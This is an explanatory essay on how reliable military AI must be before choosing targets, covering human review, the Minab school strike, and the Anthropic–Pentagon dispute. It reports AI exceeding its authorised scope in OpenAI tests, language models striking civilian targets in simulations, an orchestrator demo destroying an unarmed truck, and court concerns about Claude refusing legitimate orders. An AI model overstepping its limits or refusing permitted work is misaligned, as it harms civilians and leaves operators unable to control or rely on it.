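METR fits a curve to each model's results. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to higher success rates gives a 99 per cent horizon of about seven seconds and a 99.99 per cent horizon of a few thousandths of a second. These figures are unreliable, because no data support the curve at such high success rates and the model can do some tasks longer than seven seconds almost without fail. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, and nobody else appears to have measured one. Measuring it would take hundreds of tasks, almost all with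 clear instructions and correct answer keys, because otherwise errors in the test would outnumber the model's.

The tasks are also mostly software work, such as writing and repairing programs. A programmer can run code that fails, fix it and try again, but a drone can't undo a strike on the wrong truck. However, a person can recognise a truck in about a second, and a specialised recogniser may do so far more reliably than a language model completes a programming job. The time horizons therefore can't be used to estimate how often a drone would err, but they do show that a model that succeeds at something half the time may be very far from succeeding 99 times in 100.

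Reliability also includes staying within the limits of an order. OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters.

### The measurements beside one in 10,000

Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another, because "AI" covers software for very different tasks. By this reasoning, a language model that bombs refugee camps in a simulation is no evidence against a missile that follows a marked truck. Good results may not carry over either, so an interceptor drone's excellent performance does not show that an orchestrator can be trusted with the order "keep the airfield safe".

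A figure would be comparable with the illustrative threshold of one in 10,000 (0.01 per cent) if it gave the share of a weapon's strikes that were wrong, under known conditions, when the machine chose the targets. No published figure meets all of these criteria, and the two that come closest to meeting them are far above the threshold. The table leaves out software that suggested targets for people to approve in Gaza and Iran, because the outcome also depends on those people.

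| What someone measured | Reported figure | Comparable with 0.01% wrong strikes? |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks that Project Maven identified correctly (2024) | About 60%; under 30% in snow | No. It does not show how often Maven took other objects for tanks |
| False positives of the Zvook microphones (CSIS) | 1.6% | Partly. It is a rate of false recognition, but for sounds, and an alert does not launch a weapon |
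| Successful engagements by drones with autonomous navigation (CSIS) | 70–80% | No. People chose the targets, and most failures were probably misses |
| Ukrainian long-range drones that hit their target (RBC-Ukraine) | 10–12% | No. Air defences shot many of them down |
| Successful interceptor drones (UNITED24 Media) | 68% | No. A failure is a missed engagement |
| Anduril boats that shut down in one exercise (The Daily Upside) | More than a dozen, in an attempt to launch 30 | No. The boats attacked nothing, and the failures probably had a shared cause |
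| Simulations in which a language model struck a civilian target (*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*) | 17–67% | Partly. The model chose the targets, but each simulation contained up to 252 actions and no real weapon |
| Length of software task that Claude Opus 4.5 completed (METR) | 4 h 49 min at 50% success; 27 min at 80% | No. The tasks involved no targets |

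## What human supervision and limits on use can make up for

An army might accept a weapon that errs more often than once in 10,000 strikes if a person reviewed its attacks, or if commanders used it only where its mistakes would be rare or do little harm.

### How much a reviewer can catch

Suppose a drone searching for the blue truck would strike the wrong vehicle in one engagement out of 100, but a reviewer can stop any attack. If e is the drone's error rate and c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, the remaining error rate is:

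e × (1 − c)

If one in 100 of a drone's engagements would be wrong without review, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors reduces that to one in 500. If the reviewer sees the same misleading picture as the drone and catches only 20 per cent, one in 125 is still wrong, which is not much better than having no reviewer. To get down to one in 10,000, the reviewer would have to catch 99 per cent.

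The reviewer's catch rate also depends on which errors the machine makes. Engineers who improve a recogniser will probably first remove crude mistakes, such as taking a tractor for a truck, which a person notices most easily. People also make the mistakes that remain, such as taking a farmer's old army truck for a military vehicle. If better software cut the drone's error rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 but the reviewer's catch rate fell from 80 to 20 per cent, the error rate after review would fall only from one in 500 to one in 1,250.

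A second reviewer who also catches 80 per cent of errors would reduce the error rate from one in 500 to one in 2,500 if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, but each may check less carefully because the other is checking too.

Armies could measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the proposed attacks during exercises and counting how many the reviewers stop, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. If reviewers caught all 299 of 299 planted errors, the zero-failure formula would give a catch rate of at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Testers would also have to count the correct strikes that reviewers stop, because a reviewer who rejected every attack would have a perfect catch rate.

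### What lowers the catch rate

Operators have less time to review each decision when they supervise more machines. If 100 drones each request a decision every ten minutes, a single operator has six seconds per request. Twenty operators would each have two minutes per request, but the army would need one operator for every five drones.

People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion and give too little weight to evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe this bias as well documented and warn that language models could make it worse. A fluent recommendation with precise coordinates and ranked targets looks carefully prepared even when it isn't.

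Some of a reviewer's trust in the machine is reasonable, since a reviewer who has approved 99 correct proposals has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. But the more reliable the machine is, the less practice the reviewer gets at finding errors. If the machine errs once in 10,000 proposals and a reviewer handles 50 a day, the reviewer will be shown an error about once every 200 days.

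A human reviewer can't catch errors while the radio link is down. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors when the link works, but jamming blocks the link during half of the engagements. The overall catch rate is then 40 per cent, and an error rate of one in 100 falls only to one in 167. The result could be worse, because an enemy who jams the link may also be using decoys in the same place.

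Finally, the reviewer must know what counts as an error. A green van is clearly an error if the order names "the blue truck", but if the order is "keep the airfield safe", the reviewer has little basis for rejecting a van that has stopped outside the fence twice that day. Davidovic's claim that agents leave human judgment with little effect is most plausible in cases like this.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

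The Patriot crews that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 had the power to hold fire. One of the jets was an American F/A-18, whose pilot died. A later Center for Naval Analyses study, cited by Brookings, found that the operator in that case approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the Army study the accidents, thought the problem was the job itself. Engineers automate a task because the machine presumably does it better than a person, then leave a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. In a 2017 report that Brookings quotes, he wrote that people are "very poor" at this kind of supervision. If he is right, more careful crews would have helped only a little.

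The Army later changed how crews use the Patriot. Under the manual that Brookings describes, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. Against ballistic missiles and missiles that home in on radars, crews may choose between manual and automatic mode, and typically use automatic.

This rule might not have saved the two jets. The Patriot system mistook them for the kinds of missile that crews can still engage in automatic mode, so if the software made the same mistakes today, the rule might not require a manual decision. Human review is a weak safeguard if the machine's own classification determines which cases people review.

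### Twenty seconds per target

Israel's army has used AI to suggest targets in Gaza on a much larger scale. In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender to the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said it had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men whom it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army reportedly approved its wide use after a sample check found it 90 per cent accurate. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the men were on the list by mistake.

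One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval". According to +972, the check was often only to confirm that the target was a man. This would catch a woman the software had listed by mistake, but not a man whose phone or habits merely resembled a militant's.

At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it would take about 12,300 hours, or six weeks for a team of 50. Another officer defended relying on the software by saying that there is no time in war to examine every junior militant thoroughly. A large army probably did have time for the longer check, although extra minutes help only if the reviewer has other evidence to consult.

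The Israeli army denies much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that the supposed system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine independently whether each target is lawful. Both accounts could be partly true if officers under pressure ignored the directives, but outsiders can't check this.

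Even if the 90 per cent figure is correct, it does not mean that one strike in ten was wrong, because reviewers may have removed some names and the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. But the figure does not cover relatives and neighbours. According to the officers, the army preferred to attack junior militants at home, so a strike could be unlawful even if the software had identified the man correctly.

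Another Israeli system, the Gospel, mostly suggests buildings as targets. A review of the 2021 Gaza war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that the system had no data on what wasn't a target, because the army had discarded the cases its analysts rejected. Those cases would have helped to train the software and to estimate how often it was wrong.

### AI-supported targeting in the war with Iran

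The United States used AI heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Its forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which incorporated Anthropic's language model Claude. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to attack, and proposed how it should do so. Kane and Chaudhry give figures of roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

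A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and some sites had been on file for years. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, stressed that humans always make the final decision on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*.

On the first day, American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. People normally choose a Tomahawk's target location before launch. The strike is therefore much more relevant to human review of targets that staff prepare with AI than to autonomous weapons.

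The Pentagon had not published its investigation of the Iran school strike by mid-October 2026, and advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from anonymous officials, who told Bloomberg that the main causes were flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI.

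The school had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls between the two by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that before the war, Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and nobody from the teams that assess risks to civilians reviewed the site.

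The officials said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If both statements are accurate, the staff relied on a check that Palantir did not think it had promised.

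Earlier reports had played down the role of AI. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor blamed people in its headline, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The later findings are largely consistent with these reports. According to Zee News, there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. On the public evidence, AI contributed because people trusted it to find a problem they should have looked for themselves. It is less clear whether the software also ranked the site or proposed how to attack it, as it did for other targets.

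A CNN report complicates this account. Its sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The accounts may concern different programs or staff, which the full report could clear up.

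A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had failed to verify the target adequately and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

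Members of Congress also held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports witnesses' warnings that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), announced a discussion of trends and gaps in governance and listed five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon. The hearing therefore shows what experts worry about but is not evidence of what happened in Minab.

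Reviewers can catch more errors with independent information than with more time to study what the machine shows them. More time with the same file might not have saved the school. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. A reviewer who had a recent photograph, or the analyst's note from 2019, might have recognised the mistake in under a minute.

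Software can supply some of this independence. After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Fatigue doesn't affect such a check, but staff who come to rely on it may stop comparing photographs.

### The harm done before a person can step in

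A reviewer who misses one error may still prevent the next. Scharre therefore argues that a weapon's risk depends on both how likely it is to fail and how much harm it could do before a person can correct it. He calls this potential harm the weapon's damage potential. It rises with the weapon's power, attack speed, ammunition supply and range, and with the time a person needs to intervene.

The next example uses invented numbers. A fault causes a drone with eight small missiles to attack a civilian vehicle every two minutes, and the operator does not recognise the fault until after the first strike.

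| Supervision | Wrong engagements by one drone | Wrong engagements by 50 drones with the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike after seeing the result of the last | 1 | Up to 50 |
| A person watches and needs ten minutes to stop the drone | 5 | 250 |
| Nobody can reach the drone | 8 | 400 |

The drone is equally unreliable in every row, so a reliability figure alone would not show the difference. Scharre assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions, and is concerned about what happens in the rare conditions when it doesn't. His argument therefore doesn't depend on machines being worse than people.

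He warns that a person's power to intervene can be illusory. Someone who is not paying attention can't usefully grab the wheel of a self-driving car at high speed in dense traffic. An operator who can stop a drone only in the last two seconds of its dive can't usefully intervene either.

Scharre's remedy works only if someone soon realises that a strike was wrong. Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab. American forces were attacking an average of about 40 targets an hour, so by then they would have attacked many others, and any strike based on equally old intelligence would have carried the same risk.

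### Limits on use

Before launch, commanders can also reduce the damage a weapon could do. Scharre wrote in 2016 that militaries could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in a few situations, such as against military vehicles or under the sea, if no civilians were present and the limits on time and space were tight enough. The UN expert group and the ICRC have since proposed similar limits, each of which takes a decision away from the machine.

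| Limit | What the machine no longer decides | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Target type, such as rocket launchers only | What counts as an enemy vehicle | Fewer harmless vehicles resemble a target |
| Area, such as the track along the fence | Where to search | Excludes most civilian traffic, which raises the base rate |
| Duration, such as one night under curfew | When to stop searching | Raises the base rate and leaves less time for the situation to change |
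| Number of strikes, such as one | How many strikes are enough | Caps the harm, but makes no single strike more likely to be right |
| Absence of civilians | In most cases, whether an attack would endanger them | Raises the base rate, because most of the vehicles left are military |
| Duty to hold fire when unsure | What to do in doubtful cases | Fewer wrong engagements and more missed ones |

Together, these limits turn a general order into a much more specific one. "Keep the airfield safe" might become "Destroy one rocket launcher on the track along the fence before 4 a.m., and hold fire if people are nearby or if in doubt". The machine still has to recognise a launcher, but it no longer has to work out what threatens the airfield.

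The combined effect can be large. The next table starts from the earlier order to destroy any enemy vehicle in the sector, with the same recogniser, which finds 95 per cent of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The drones attack everything they flag. In the last two rows, they may attack only vehicles with a visible rocket rack, so they recognise 80 per cent of targets and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of other vehicles. All the numbers are invented.

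| Order | Vehicles examined | Targets among them | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any enemy vehicle in the sector | 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| Only on the track along the fence | 100 | 8 | 7.6 | 0.92 | 11% |
| Also only during the night curfew | 20 | 6 | 5.7 | 0.14 | 2.4% |
| Also only with a visible rocket rack | 20 | 6 | 4.8 | 0.014 | 0.3% |
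| Also with a reviewer who catches 80% of errors | 20 | 6 | 4.8 | 0.003 | 0.06% |

With three limits and a reviewer, the share of wrong strikes is almost 900 times lower, but still about six times the illustrative threshold of one in 10,000. The drones also destroy about half as many enemy vehicles as before. An enemy who learned of the limits could reduce that number further by driving on another road or before dark, or by covering the rocket racks.

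Limits on use also depend on people being right about who is in the area. Someone driving during a curfew may be an insurgent or may be taking a sick child to hospital. A commander who declares an area free of civilians relies on intelligence that can be out of date, as the file on the school in Minab was.

A duty to hold fire when unsure works only if the drone can detect its own uncertainty. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition software identified animals or everyday objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, in pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. Newer models may handle those pictures better, but a high confidence score still doesn't prove that what is in view resembles the drone's training data.

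For doubtful cases, Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses study, recommends "tactical patience", letting an uncrewed vehicle move closer to check whether a threat is real. The drone could fly low enough to see whether the blue truck is carrying rockets or hay bales, even if the driver could then shoot at it.

### Writing the rules of engagement into software

Limits are more dependable if the machine cannot bypass them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes such limits for AI agents in general, expressly including autonomous weapons. Every AI system would be registered to an identified person or organisation. A machine-readable legal document would govern what the system may do, and software would check each act against it as it happens. For military use, the paper suggests that the mission plan could serve as this document.

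For the drone at the airfield, such a plan might allow a strike only if all of these conditions hold:

- the drone is inside the boundary and the target is more than 200 m from the clinic;
- it is not yet 4 a.m.;
- the drone has not used its one permitted strike;
- the vehicle's match score is above the approved threshold;
- the camera detects nobody within 50 m of the vehicle.

A short program can check the time, the position and the number of strikes, but the match score and the search for people depend on the recogniser. If the recogniser mistakes a farmer's truck for a launcher, or misses a man in the vehicle's shadow, the program will apply the rule correctly and still allow a wrong engagement.

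The main objection is that no one can write proportionality as a rule of this kind. Harm to civilians and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on circumstances that perhaps only the commander knows. Destroying the truck may bring a large advantage an hour before 20 aircraft land, but very little after they have left.

Software can help with part of the assessment. A senior Israeli military source told the Guardian that an algorithm estimates how many civilians remain in a building before a strike and shows the result as a green, yellow or red signal. But a person has to decide how many civilians should turn the signal red, and the right number varies by target.

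Programmers could avoid having the machine weigh civilian lives against military advantage by setting a stricter rule than the law requires, such as never firing if the camera detects any civilian within range of the explosion. This works well for a truck that the army can attack later, but poorly when rockets are about to hit a crowded barracks. An enemy could also exploit the rule by parking its launchers beside houses.

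### Speed and broken links

Military supporters of autonomy can reply that all this supervision defeats the purpose of autonomous weapons, which armies buy because people are slow and radio links fail. Brookings points out that involving a person in missile defence causes a delay that makes the defenders less likely to hit the incoming missile.

Suppose a ship detects ten missiles 15 km away, each flying at 300 m per second. They will arrive in 50 seconds, so a sailor who reviews them one at a time has five seconds for each. If the sailor spends an extra ten seconds on one missile, two others could get through.

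The argument about radio links is just as serious. If a drone may fire only after a person approves, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the radio. The enemy may also be able to locate the drone from its video transmissions and the operator from the replies. Drones required to hold fire whenever they lose contact would be least useful against the best-equipped enemy.

These points justify autonomy in some uses much better than in others. For the ship, seconds matter, most of the fast objects flying straight at it are probably missiles, and the targets have nobody on board. Its captain can review the situation before switching on the automatic mode and switch it off when an airliner approaches. But a parked truck may not move for an hour, and a drone with enough fuel can circle while an officer looks at the video. At Minab the file was years old, so the enemy had not forced anyone to decide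 within seconds.

Ukraine's experience, where jamming is intense, also suggests that armies can gain much of the benefit of autonomy without handing the choice of target to software. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to strike to a person. One developer said that automatic targeting captures less than half the targets because the others are camouflaged. Drone companies would have a commercial reason to automate this decision if they thought the software was good enough.

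Careful checks do not always slow a system down. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has mapped how a system fails, soldiers stop trusting it and work around it. A commander who knows that a drone is reliable on one road at night can let it act immediately in those conditions, instead of having a nervous operator question every proposal.

An army could also decide in advance how much freedom a drone keeps when it loses contact. If an operator has already marked a truck and seen that nobody is near it, the drone might be allowed to finish an attack that will take another 20 seconds. If the drone has only a description of the truck, it could keep searching and save its images until the link returns. A drone ordered to "keep the airfield safe" could keep watching the road but would not be allowed to attack anything new.

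## What developers and militaries say about the gap

Either the military that flies a drone or the company that supplies its software can set a rule that stops the drone from attacking new targets while it is out of contact. Since late 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has argued with the AI company Anthropic over which of them may set such limits. Other AI companies, weapons makers, officers and governments have also taken positions. Many think current AI is not ready to kill without supervision, but they draw very different conclusions from that.

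### Anthropic's two exceptions

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the company's terms for the Pentagon permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

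Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He writes that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough" today to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involvement. He adds that without proper oversight such weapons cannot exercise the judgment of trained troops, and that the guardrails they need do not exist yet. He does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He calls partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and writes that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense".

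Under these terms, an officer could probably use Claude to plan the search for the blue truck and compare images of possible matches, as long as a person chose the vehicle to attack. The officer could not order Claude to "destroy any enemy vehicle in this sector" and let it pick and attack vehicles without a person checking its choices.

Anthropic also offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but Amodei says the Pentagon did not accept. If the Pentagon preferred another supplier, Anthropic said it would help it switch without disrupting operations. In a January email quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and did not second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

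That is Anthropic's best argument. The company that trained a model has seen failures that a customer may not have seen, and manufacturers often refuse to sell a product for a use in which it would be unsafe. But Amodei's statement doesn't include an error rate or test results, or say what evidence would change his mind. A reader cannot tell whether he expects Claude to attack the wrong truck one time in ten or one time in 5,000. The public measurements of other systems are consistent with his conclusion, but nobody has published a test of Claude in a weapon.

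The exception is also narrow. When an interviewer asked Amodei in June about the American strike on the school in Minab, he said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with it, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. People had approved that target. Anthropic's limit therefore does not cover errors that pass through human review, which have so far killed far more people than any weapon directed by a language model.

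Anthropic also cannot enforce the limit by technical means. The limit is a contract term, and the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude or shut the model down after delivery.

### The Pentagon's answer

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. After the talks failed, he accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

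The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to the Trump administration, made the same case to the courts in more measured terms. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It says a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology puts operations at risk even if it never intends sabotage.

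This is a serious argument. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president who wages war badly. A unit that plans around a model also needs to know it can still use the model tomorrow. Even a dispute over what a contract means could make officers hesitate in the middle of an operation.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports a podcast interview in which he described scenarios he had put to Amodei. In one, Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system, has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Michael said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and he considered an autonomous response low-risk because it would take place in space against something that was attacking. He also asked who could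 object to a laser that shoots down drones above a base full of sleeping soldiers.

Michael says Anthropic offered an exception for the missile and then another for a drone swarm. He rejected this approach because he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

Both examples are easy cases for autonomy, like a ship's defence against incoming missiles, and much easier than a swarm searching a road for trucks. It is also unclear why the missile defence or the laser would need a language model, since ships have used much simpler software to defend themselves for decades. If Golden Dome used specialised software, Amodei's objection to frontier models might not apply to it.

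Exceptions for particular uses fit the evidence on reliability better than a blanket permission, because a model can be dependable at one task and poor at another. But negotiating each new use with a supplier could delay a military by months. A permission for all lawful uses avoids this delay by letting the Pentagon decide on each use itself.

Michael told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception, which would be absurd with 90 seconds to stop a missile. But the court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any say over operational decisions beyond its two usage limits.

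The Pentagon also says it does not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as its spokesman Sean Parnell wrote in February. It could abide by that statement and still use Claude in a way that Anthropic forbids, because "involvement" can mean very little. A commander who launches a drone with the order "destroy any enemy vehicle in this sector" is involved, although the drone chooses every target. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike.

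A contract for all lawful uses leaves the reliability threshold to the law, which has no numerical standard, and to the officials who review weapons. Michael is one of those officials, because the directive requires his office to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins. He told the podcast that the military is working on procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. If the procedures set different standards for the laser and the truck, they could address much of what worries Anthropic.

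### Two courts and two kinds of failure

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which excluded it from defence work. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and challenges only the designation. No court has therefore had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to use in a weapon, though both rulings depended partly on what might go wrong with it.

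| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by anyone, with or without a bad motive |
| Outcome | For Anthropic: the government unlawfully punished its public criticism | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one: Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
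| View of Claude | No riskier than any other "black box" model | Might refuse to work in an operation, because Anthropic trains it to decline some tasks |

The DC Circuit majority feared that the software would do too little. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

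Anthropic warns mainly about wrong engagements, and the Pentagon about missed ones. Both could be right about the same model, because software ordered to keep an airfield safe might both attack a taxi and refuse to stop a real attack. A commander would learn far more from a trial that counted both errors than from either side's warning, but neither has published such a trial.

The evidence of refusals is thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government relied on two episodes. In one, Claude declined to answer researchers at a federal agency. In the other, Anthropic allegedly said that a possible military operation would breach its terms.

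The district court's record makes both look less alarming. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use of its tools in the operation.

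The two incidents show that refusals happen, but they are too few to estimate how often a model would refuse a legitimate order in combat. Even one refusal per 1,000 legitimate orders might be too many for a missile-defence crew.

The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as saying he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

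Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's note, says such petitions are usually unlikely to succeed, but that this one has a better chance because of the dissent and the conflicting ruling in California. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

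Seventeen former national security officials support the petition. In a filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. This could affect reliability, because a developer that found a dangerous weakness in its model would have a reason not to write a restriction into its terms, and the military might discover the weakness only while using the model.

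In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. In November Michael repeated on CNBC that the company was a supply-chain risk, and said its terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions go well beyond the two exceptions. But RedState reported in September that Anthropic had permitted weapons development, and Amodei's February statement listed operational planning among Claude's existing military uses. Either the terms have changed or Michael described them imprecisely.

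### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Michael said in March that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. He did not quote the wording that Google and xAI accepted on autonomous weapons. OpenAI published an extract from its contract, which permits use for all lawful purposes and provides that OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

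How much the clause prohibits depends on the condition at the end. If senior officials approved a drone under Directive 3000.09 for the order "destroy any enemy vehicle in this sector", department policy would not require a person to choose each vehicle, and the clause would probably not stop an OpenAI model from directing the drone. OpenAI has said that the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so a later, looser directive would not widen what the contract permits, but the 2023 directive already allows a great deal.

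OpenAI also relies on how it delivers the software. It said the Pentagon would use its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and that its own security-cleared staff would stay involved. A drone whose link is jammed could not use such a model, but an orchestrator in a data centre could still send tasks to every drone that remained in contact. The arrangement also doesn't cover the models OpenAI has released for anyone to download, such as the one in the orchestrator bids.

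OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. A leaked memo attributed to Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". The two companies compete for the same customers, so neither is neutral. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, sided with Anthropic in court.

Google has moved furthest from its earlier position. In 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, it pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It withdrew that pledge in February 2025. xAI is competing in the orchestrator contest.

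No AI company appears to have published the error rate at which it would let its model choose targets. A company could reasonably decline to, because a single number would mean little without the type of order and the operating conditions, and customers or courts might treat it as a guarantee. But calling a model "not reliable enough" implies that some level of reliability would be enough. Anthropic could say, for example, that it would consider letting its model carry out the order "destroy the blue truck 500 m east of the airfield" in open country once independent testers had seen no wrong engagement in 30,000 trials. The Pentagon could then dispute the figure or start the trials.

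OpenAI could do the same for the uses its contract leaves open. A company that accepts all lawful uses has also taken a view on reliability, if only that the customer should decide.

### The companies that build the weapons

Scout AI says its agents can replan according to the commander's intent instead of blindly carrying out the old plan. In the company's February demonstration, its orchestrator sent a drone to blow up an unarmed truck. The company estimates that the technology would need a year or more before it was ready for deployment.

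Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, thinks it is good for start-ups to push the limits of the technology, but he warned against mistaking their demonstrations for fielded systems with "military-grade reliability". By the zero-failure formula, a single successful demonstration shows with 95 per cent confidence only that a system works at least 5 per cent of the time.

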